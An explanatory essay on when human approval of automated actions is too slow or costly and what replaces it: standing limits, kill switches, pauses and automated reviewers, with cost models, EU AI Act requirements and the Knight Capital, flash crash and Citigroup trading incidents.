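# When Human Approval Costs Too Much: Fast and Exploratory AI Systems

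## What a human approval costs, and what can replace it

Automated systems place stock orders, brake cars, drive robots across Mars and write software. Many of them must stop before certain steps and continue only after a person approves. Each such stopping point is an approval gate, and engineers often call the arrangement "human in the loop". For example, a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, may pause for approval before it deletes a folder.

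Human approval lets a person catch a mistake before it does damage, and it makes an identifiable person responsible for the step. But it takes time and attention. Some systems must act before any person could answer. Others take too many steps for people to read, and some are useful mainly because they try things that no reviewer would have picked. In those cases engineers have had to replace approval with something else, usually giving up some control.

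### The alternatives to approval

| Arrangement | How it works | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The system stops and may go on only after a person says yes | The system waits |
| Veto | The system goes ahead unless a person stops it in time | The action takes effect |
| Standing limit | People set a boundary in advance, such as a maximum order size or a list of permitted actions, and a machine enforces it | The limit still holds |
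| Kill switch | A control stops the whole system or cancels everything it has pending | The system keeps running |
| Safe fallback | The system does something people chose beforehand, such as pulling over or cancelling | The fallback begins |
| Automated reviewer | A second program, often another AI model, allows or blocks each action | The program decides alone |
| Review after the fact | A person checks the results once the system has acted | The results stand, errors included |

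These arrangements differ most in the last column. If nobody responds, a gate blocks the action but a veto lets it proceed, so a veto is only as reliable as the person watching. A standing limit works with nobody watching, but the people who set it had to judge a whole class of actions before seeing the particular case.

Real systems mix these approaches. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe three common ways of involving a person in an agent's work: approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt an otherwise independent agent when, for example, it meets an irreversible operation or has low confidence. The same agents usually also run under standing limits, such as a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment that contains mistakes). *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design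 Patterns* (2026) describes a popular combination in which one set of rules always blocks certain actions, another always allows certain actions, and a person reviews only what neither set covers. This leaves the person fewer actions to review, but an allow rule that is too broad lets a dangerous action through without review.

Most deployed agents still depend on frequent human attention. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes (summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

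A human approval gate can fail in four ways. The answer can come too late, there can be more requests than reviewers can handle, or reviewers can stop reading the requests. The gate can also block the unfamiliar steps needed for exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them. These failures need different remedies. For example, adding a second reviewer halves the queue but doesn't help if the answer still arrives after a crash.

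### Answers that come too late

Every decision has a time budget, the time between a system noticing that it must act and the moment when acting no longer helps. An approval is possible only if

transmission + noticing + understanding + deciding ≤ time budget.

Transmission time covers both sending the request and returning the answer. Noticing time is how long the person takes to turn to the request. Suppose transmission takes 0.4 seconds in total, and the person needs 2 seconds to notice the request, 5 to understand it and 1 to decide. The answer arrives after 8.4 seconds, which is soon enough for a system that can wait half a minute but too late for one that has only three seconds. When a driverless taxi in traffic waits for a remote worker to confirm what it sees, the answer has to arrive before the taxi must act.

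Average response times can be misleading. A reviewer who usually answers within 8 seconds but sometimes takes 40 will miss a 30-second limit on the slow answers, so the designer has to test those cases and choose a safe fallback for them.

The time a reviewer needs to understand a decision is the easiest part of the approval delay to underestimate. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, follow the agent's plan over many steps, remember what it has already done, and anticipate unintended results. Current interfaces give little help with any of this, and a faster connection doesn't shorten the time it takes. A reviewer can meet the deadline by approving without understanding, but then the approval step no longer checks anything.

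### More requests than reviewers

An approval gate can pass the deadline test for each request and still fail under the total volume. If a system sends one reviewer 200 actions an hour and each takes 20 seconds to read, the reviewer needs about 67 minutes to read each hour's actions, so the queue keeps growing even if the reviewer never takes a break.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes this as a general constraint, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer's time per item at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, the reviewer can't review every item at that depth. In the example, C is 3,600 seconds, so the reviewer can either leave one request in ten unread or cut each reading from 20 seconds to 18. That cut is small, but at 400 requests an hour the reviewer would have only 9 seconds for each.

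Some evidence from patent offices suggests that people make worse decisions when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. Researchers could observe both the drop in review time and the change in decisions, though patent examination is very different from clicking "approve" on a shell command.

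Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years, because the remaining load keeps compounding. Slowing the growth in load helps far more. Naito says the constraint is an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the argument concerns institutions that anybody can send work to, such as courts and journals. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them, though it may not want to.

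The amount of human review a system needs is also hard to guess from its general performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, until approving becomes a habit. It lowers the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or machine, blocks. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. A fatigued reviewer still leaves a record of approvals, which makes the failure hard to see from outside.

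*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the review of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A program scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer blocked every dangerous action it received until the number of requests reached its capacity. Each further request lowered its catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%.

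With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, full review let 39% through, and the best setting, which sent 72% of actions, let 22% through. In this model, sending more actions for review made the system less safe past a certain point, because routine requests used up the attention needed for dangerous ones.

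This is a simulation, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody fitted that curve to real people, and the simulated reviewer never rests. The absolute levels are also poor because the scoring program was weak on a hard set. The study does establish that sending everything to a person is not automatically the cautious choice. It also shows that what counts as "dangerous" can depend on the reviewing style. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in different styles, it marked 87 as safe in the pragmatic style and 45 in the cautious one.

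Fatigue is only one reason for a low catch rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault, a problem more rest would not have helped much.

An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch bad actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known bad actions into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. It also suggests having people judge real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their judgments with what reviewers catch under the normal workload. The difference measures how much the workload impairs review.

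### Unfamiliar steps

Common design advice is to scrutinize whatever is new most closely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists novelty among the reasons to interrupt an agent, along with irreversibility, wide scope, low confidence and high cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends human review for novel actions and automatic approval for low-risk, reversible ones.

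This is sensible for preventing accidents, since nobody has seen what a new kind of action does, but it requires approval where that hinders exploration most. A reviewer can see the possible harm of an odd step, but its benefit is information that nobody has yet, and the step may look like a waste of time until several more have followed. The chance of a refusal also grows with the number of steps. Suppose a reviewer approves nine in ten familiar steps and half of unfamiliar ones, and each decision is independent. A path of five familiar steps will be fully approved 59% of the time, and a path of five unfamiliar steps about 3% of the time. The reviewer could therefore be attentive, quick and right about each step on its own, and still block almost every discovery that depends on several unfamiliar steps.

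These percentages are invented, and how much real searches lose this way would have to be measured. But the mechanism differs from the other three. Better staffing doesn't affect it, and a more careful reviewer may make it worse. It might help if people set limits on what the system may try and then checked the results, instead of judging each step on its own.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that an answer can arrive in time. A simple rule then tells whether to ask for it. Review an action only if

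catch rate × expected harm > reading cost + delay cost.

Expected harm is the probability that an action is harmful times the damage it would do. An action with a 1 in 200 chance of causing $1,000 of damage has an expected harm of $5. If reading it takes $0.50 of a person's time and the wait costs $1, the review costs $1.50. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.8 prevents $4.00 of harm on average, so the review is worth $2.50 after costs. With a catch rate of 0.1, the reviewer prevents only $0.50 of harm, and the review loses $1 on average.

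The action is the same in both cases. The break-even catch rate is 0.3, and a reviewer's catch rate can fall below that in an afternoon. On Turan's assumed curve with a capacity of 25, it reaches 0.3 at the sixtieth request, after which every further review of a $5 action costs more than it saves. The action may still be unsafe, but under the rule this reviewer, in this state, is a bad way to protect against it, and the money would be better spent on a standing limit or on reducing the number of requests.

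The rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer blocks 5% of harmless actions, and each would have brought in $10, every review costs about $0.50 more and the gain in the first case falls to $2.00. For a system that explores, the loss from false alarms can outweigh the other terms, because a blocked experiment may have had a large value that nobody will find out.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies a related problem in which an agent lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. The model includes a fee for submitting the question, another fee for the answer, and a cost for each period of waiting. If the next search has probability q of succeeding, it saves on average q × (answer fee + cost of the expected wait), which the agent should compare with the cost of searching. For a task that is stuck on one missing item, the best policy is to search until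 a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. As in the approval rule, the costs are reading and delay, and a slow reviewer makes it worthwhile for the agent to search longer before asking.

Some actions should not be decided by this calculation. In the decision framework of *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent compares the expected value of acting, asking and staying silent. But where its authorisation is unknown, it may only ask, whatever the expected value of acting.

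### Errors that spread

The rule above treats each action separately. Agents often build on their own earlier work, so an error that nobody caught becomes the input for later steps. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's page and repeats the bad order forty times before anybody looks. Their book, a preprint from October 2026, offers a small model of how much to review in such a case. The expected cost per action is

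T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, from 0 (a person reviews everything) to 1 (a person reviews nothing). The cost of reviewing one action is c_r, and the expected harm from one unreviewed action, before any spreading, is h. The parameter β sets how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The first term is the organisation's total cost of reviewing, and the second is the expected harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than a because of βa.

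If β is zero there is no middle way. Review everything when h is larger than c_r, and otherwise nothing. With spreading, the cheapest point can lie in between. Setting the slope of T to zero gives −c_r + h + 2βha = 0, and therefore

a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh),

where a* is the best share of unreviewed actions, provided that it falls between 0 and 1.

The book gives an example with β = 1.5 and a harm per action that is "a third of review cost", and prints a* = 0.78. For exactly one third, the formula gives (1 − 1/3)/(2 × 1.5 × 1/3) = 2/3, or about 0.67. Getting 0.78 requires a ratio of harm to review cost of 0.30, so "a third" is probably a loose rounding of that number. If the ratio is exactly one third, the correct policy is to review a third of the actions, but the book recommends reviewing about a fifth. The total cost curve is flat near its minimum, so using 0.78 instead of 0.67 raises the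 total cost by less than 1%.

Darapaneni and colleagues' formula sometimes favors giving an agent complete freedom, although they conclude that an agent whose expected harm per action (h) is smaller than the cost of a review (c_r) should get only partial freedom. With β = 1.5, a* exceeds 1 when h/c_r is below 0.25, and the best policy under the model is then to review nothing. Partial review is best only when h/c_r is between 0.25 and 1. At a ratio of 0.8, the model would leave just 8% of actions unreviewed.

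The model's larger weakness is that it assumes a perfect reviewer. A reviewed action costs c_r and carries no harm, which means the reviewer catches every error, never tires and never blocks anything useful. If the reviewer instead has a catch rate of r, and the missed errors do their harm without spreading, the optimal unreviewed share becomes (c_r − rh)/(2βh). In the one-third example, this share rises from 0.67 to 0.73 for r = 0.8 and to 0.97 for r = 0.1, so a poor reviewer is a reason to review less and look for protection elsewhere.

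Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the parameters and that their figures only illustrate shape. They also add two constraints that a real organisation would face. The law may require review of some actions whatever it costs, and the available staff must be able to handle the reviews that the formula recommends, which is Naito's inequality. The practical result is a different review share for each class of action.

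### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and watch how it operates. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

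The article calls for powers to intervene, which in the terms used above are a veto, a kill switch and a safe fallback, along with enough information to use them. It does not require approval before each action, so a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour could comply without approval gates.

The one exception covers certain biometric systems. When one of them identifies a person, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a true approval gate, and the recital justifies it by the serious consequences of a wrong match. Union or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

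These requirements are not yet binding. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. They will apply to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028.

A legal power to intervene is useful only to the extent that reviewers have the time and attention to use it. Naito objects that Article 14 assumes reviewers can scrutinise everything they oversee, however much there is. If a person needs eight seconds to respond and the system has only three, an override button fails the deadline test just as an approval button does.

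In May 2026, Singapore brought together researchers, AI developers and government institutes to seek a consensus on AI safety. They went further on approvals, concluding that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. They recommend that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review cover the rest. An agent that has proved reliable could then work under looser approval requirements. That seems reasonable for work that resembles what the agent has done before, but a good record is much weaker evidence about a step that nobody has tried.

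## Automated trading: limits, pauses and stop buttons instead of approvals

Systems that trade shares and futures face some of the shortest deadlines in automation. Banks and trading firms stopped approving individual orders long ago. When the controls that replaced approval failed, regulators investigated and published what happened, often to the second, so trading offers some of the best-documented cases of machines acting without human approval.

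### How an order reaches the exchange

An investor who wants to sell a million shares rarely offers them all at once, because such a large offer would push the price down. Instead, a trader enters one "parent" order, and a program splits it into many small "child" orders. One common strategy, called VWAP (volume-weighted average price), sizes the child orders by how much of the stock usually trades at each time of day. Another program, the router, chooses an exchange for each child order. The exchange's computer matches the order with one already waiting or adds it to the order book, the list of unmatched orders. The exchange reports completed trades to the trader's firm, whose programs use the reports to decide what to send next.

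A person can approve the parent order, but there are far too many child orders to approve individually. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises large banks in the UK. Its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading business describes an extreme case. In May 2021 a software fault generated about 600 orders a second in a single stock and a total of 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would have needed almost 1,500 hours.

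Stopping the fault also involved an approval. The exchange discovered the abnormal orders at 14:27. The bank's IT staff asked a trading desk for permission to cancel them, and finished cancelling by 14:45. It is unclear how much of those 18 minutes was spent waiting for permission, but at 600 orders a second, almost 650,000 more could have been sent in that time, so any approval needed to use a kill switch has to be quick.

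Sending fewer orders wouldn't remove the deadlines, because other traders set them. When news changes what a share is worth, firms with orders waiting at the exchange rush to cancel them, while other firms rush to trade at the old price. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied these races using message data from the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary order-book data leave out, so they show the losers as well as the winners. For companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, the study found about one race per minute in each company's shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

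Light travels about 3 kilometres in 10 millionths of a second. If a firm can allow only that much extra delay, a reviewer more than 1.5 kilometres away is too far for the request and answer to make the round trip in time, even if she decides instantly. Distance matters so much to trading firms that they put their computers in the same data centre as the exchange's, as the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains.

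Most trading volume falls outside these races, and a pension fund buying over several days has time to ask a person. But that person approves only the plan, and the program still places the smaller "child" orders by itself.

### Who pays for a delay

Losing a race costs a firm money, but it is less clear that the public loses anything if every firm is slower. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges create these races by handling messages one at a time in the order they arrive.

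Suppose a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, is selling shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.02. The market maker sends a cancellation while nine other firms send orders to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first one time in ten, and otherwise the market maker loses 2 pence a share. It has to recover these losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, so ordinary investors end up paying for them. Each firm also has a reason to spend heavily on being slightly faster than its rivals, even though the price would reach £10.02 almost as soon whichever firm was first.

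Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. If the news comes earlier, the market maker has time to cancel, and firms that want to buy must compete on price instead of speed.

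On this view, a firm that slows only itself bears the whole cost, because it loses races to faster firms. If the exchange slows everyone, the races mostly disappear and the public loses little. A firm therefore can't judge the social value of its speed from what it would lose by adding an approval gate.

Aquilina and colleagues found that an average race is worth only about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move) and that six firms account for over 80% of the wins and losses. They estimate that the races act as a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They also estimate that market designs that ended the races would lower the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Extrapolating from London data, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets. Budish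 is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent test of his proposal.

Defenders of continuous trading reply that speed is useful because a market maker that can update its prices quickly takes less risk and can offer better ones. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Batching also makes investors wait for each auction without knowing its price, and an exchange that is the only one to adopt auctions may lose business to its rivals.

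The reply is a good argument against returning to the pace of human traders, but much weaker evidence that the last few millionths of a second of speed are valuable, since most of the benefit may have come from replacing people with programs.

Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would still be too fast for human approval, which took 8.4 seconds in the earlier example. If auctions were that far apart, prices of related shares and futures could move while investors waited, exposing them to real risk. The economists argue for slowing machines relative to one another, and the controls on those machines still have to be automatic.

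### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Exchanges can also briefly pause trading when prices move too violently. The best-known example comes from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash jointly and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010.

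Markets were already nervous about European government debt when an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it was selling.

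The people who set the 9% limit tied it to trading volume, which grew in the crisis. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 1,800 in the next, and if 60,000 did, it would sell 5,400. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought the first contracts it sold and then began trading them with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, the CFTC and SEC found, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and according to CNNMoney (2010) the algorithm responded by selling more. A limit on price, or on the number of contracts per minute, would have held it back.

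At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. CME designed this "stop logic" to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a set level and can then push it low enough to trigger more. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened without anyone approving it.

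Prices stabilised, and the E-mini began to recover. The seller's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a report in the futures trade publication FOW. So the recovery did not depend on stopping the program that had set off the fall. Trading conditions were still fragile, however. The futures industry group FIA reported CFTC staff as saying that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

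The pause covered only E-minis and could not supply buyers in other markets. At about the same time, a second collapse began in individual shares, where many automated traders had withdrawn. Some sell orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices so absurd that nobody expects to trade at them. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier.

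CME Group (2010) says that the pause let traders supply the missing orders and ultimately led to the rally, but CME runs the exchange and had a reason to praise its own safeguard. The regulators wrote more cautiously that selling pressure eased in part and interest in buying increased (quoted in Drum, 2010). The timing, to the second, makes it plausible that the pause helped. But one episode can't show what prices would have done without it, and by then they had already fallen far enough to attract some buyers.

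Five seconds is at least half a million times as long as a typical London race, which gives a trading program ample time to recalculate but a person barely enough to see that something has happened. An advisory committee to the two agencies concluded that the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause long enough for people to find out whether a rumour is true would have to last minutes, so a false alarm would do more harm by stopping all trading for longer.

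### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

An exchange's pause limits how far prices fall, but it doesn't protect a firm from its own software. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an error in its order router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually detailed account, though it comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

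The error began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split parent orders into child orders, and a counter stopped it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If anything switched the function on again, it would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

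In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote replacement code and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July a technician copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

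From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before any harm occurred.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. From 212 parent orders, the router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These produced 4 million executions, nearly 1,500 a second, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, where it had sold shares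 it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building at the open. Their monitoring tool reported positions only after trades had happened, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so a person had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The SEC found no procedures that told staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

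Knight had set a $2 million limit on the "33 Account", the internal account where the unexplained positions collected, but no automatic control blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The two unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the episode. If they had grown evenly and all passed through that account, enforcing the limit would have stopped new orders within a second of the first error. At the same rate, even a $100 million limit would have stopped them after about 40 seconds and prevented most of the loss.

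A different control could have worked without a dollar limit. The SEC notes that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A program that did so would have found almost immediately that a completed parent order was still producing new trades. This comparison is a better test for that fault than a limit on total exposure, but it covers only one kind of error, while the limit covers many.

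Human approval of individual orders would have been useless at 1,500 executions a second. The software installation was the last step slow enough for a person to judge. Approving it would have been easy, because Knight had several days between first copying the code and the market opening. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have found the missed server.

### Citigroup's confirmed mistake

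On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business had a chance to stop an error before it reached the market. The trader was hedging a client's trade and meant to sell $58 million worth of shares in a basket, a group of stocks traded together. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value. The system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

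The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates market conduct in the UK, explains why the mistake was hard to see. A tool that traders often used to build such baskets was unavailable that morning. The data feed for the index price was also unavailable, so the system substituted a price of −1. As a result, the field the trader relied on showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the basket's actual total, but the trader did not check them.

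At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. It showed only the first 18, and the trader could proceed without scrolling to the rest. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks. The soft block on total basket size should have been the most useful, but the price feed was down, so it showed only a message that the value could not be found. The trader overrode the soft blocks. A final confirmation box then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

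Automatic controls then removed most of what the trader had confirmed:

| Stage | What happened | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | 349 stock orders | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 orders stopped | $196 billion |
| Trader's confirmation | No further orders stopped | $196 billion |
| Entry to the execution system | Seven orders rejected | $189 billion |
| Controls during execution | 242 orders suspended | About $25 billion |
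| Trader's cancellation at 09:10:30 | All remaining orders cancelled | $1.4 billion already sold |

The hard blocks that worked at order entry applied to each stock separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. During execution, other controls suspended orders for reasons such as an excessive rate of messages or a large price move. The VWAP program also helped by spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so only a small part had reached the market when the trader cancelled.

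The $1.4 billion was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. After a 30% discount for settling, the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total.

A limit on the value of a whole basket would have stopped the order completely. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a hard block in 2013 and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion, but nobody had extended it to London. The limit did not need to be precise, because $4 billion is 69 times the value of the intended sale and less than a hundredth of the value of the mistaken one.

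The confirmations failed for several reasons. They went to the person who had made the mistake, and who had just seen a number that seemed to confirm the order was right. The serious warnings were hard to spot among hundreds of others. They may also have been routine. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the warning pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The bank's own auditors had reported in August of that year that managers in the region did not monitor whether traders had good reasons for their overrides. This looks like approval fatigue, which researchers have measured more directly in software work. But we can't tell from one trader's clicks on one morning whether the cause was fatigue or a misleading display.

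The people assigned to watch the orders did no better. The team that normally monitored them was on leave, and the desk covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As prices fell, that desk called colleagues and read newswires to find out what was happening. Another monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an e-mail about them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

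The trader noticed a problem at 09:07, when a risk system showed a short position of $800 million and growing instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order system, recognised the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything three and a half minutes later. The warnings had failed to prevent the error, but the trader caught it because the risk system displayed a single total that plainly contradicted what the trader knew.

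### What the rules require

US and EU rules for automated trading rely on limits that machines enforce and on people who set, test and monitor them. In the US the main rule is 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The controls must also detect duplicate orders and errors that build up over a short period, since a thousand ordinary-looking orders can do as much damage as one huge order.

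Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. These steps can accomplish little, as they did at Knight. Its compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied the rule after a review that mostly listed existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this error was unintentional and that nobody had noticed it. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the agency brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

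The EU's main technical rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and the firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so a kill switch at Knight would have left the firm holding whatever it had already bought.

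The regulation requires human approval at points where a person has time to give it. A person designated by senior management must authorise a new algorithm, or a substantial change to one, before the firm deploys it. Firms must also count how often an algorithm repeats the same strategy, and switch the system off at a preset number until a designated member of staff turns it back on. These controls, which Knight's router lacked, let an algorithm trade freely until it reaches the limit.

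One weakness of limits is that people stop checking whether they still make sense. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing sharply, Citigroup raised the price move at which one control suspended trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. The FCA found that nobody reviewed the new level until after the incident two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

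Limits can also be too easy to change. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in an automatic pricing system without the committee approval that the bank's policy required, and 31 of them were increases. The traders didn't know they needed approval, according to the PRA. A hard limit that a trader can raise alone works much like a soft warning. Requiring approval for such changes does little harm, because a firm should seldom need to raise a limit within seconds.

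Tight limits can also do harm, because a control that stops every suspicious order will stop some legitimate ones, perhaps while a firm is trying to reduce its risk in a falling market. The official accounts of Knight and Citigroup describe errors that got through, so they contain almost no evidence about how often controls stop legitimate orders. They strongly support very loose limits on total exposure, which ordinary trading hardly ever reaches, but they don't show exactly how tight a firm's narrower limits should be.

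### AI agents that propose trades

Traditional trading algorithms follow rules that their developers chose. Newer systems may learn a strategy from data, or use a language model to read the news and propose a trade, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of advanced AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress, which would make shocks worse. Approving trades one by one is a poor defence against this, since each trade could look sensible to its reviewer.

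US banking agencies have not yet issued detailed rules for AI agents. Their April 2026 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) say in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that this gives banks flexibility but leaves them unsure what supervisors expect. They describe Singapore's financial regulator as more prescriptive about the controls that operate while an agent runs. The US guidance concerns banking in general and does not loosen the market access rule, so if an AI agent trades through a broker, its orders must still pass the broker's limits.

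Hsu, the lead author, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. In the working draft, circulated in September 2026, he and his colleagues propose that every agent in a financial firm have a "reliability profile". This is a testable claim about how independently and in what setting the agent works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The profile lapses if the firm makes a material change, such as giving the agent more powerful actions or removing an important control. A profile for an agent that proposes share trades might allow it to read market data and draft orders, forbid it to transfer money, and require a person to approve each order.

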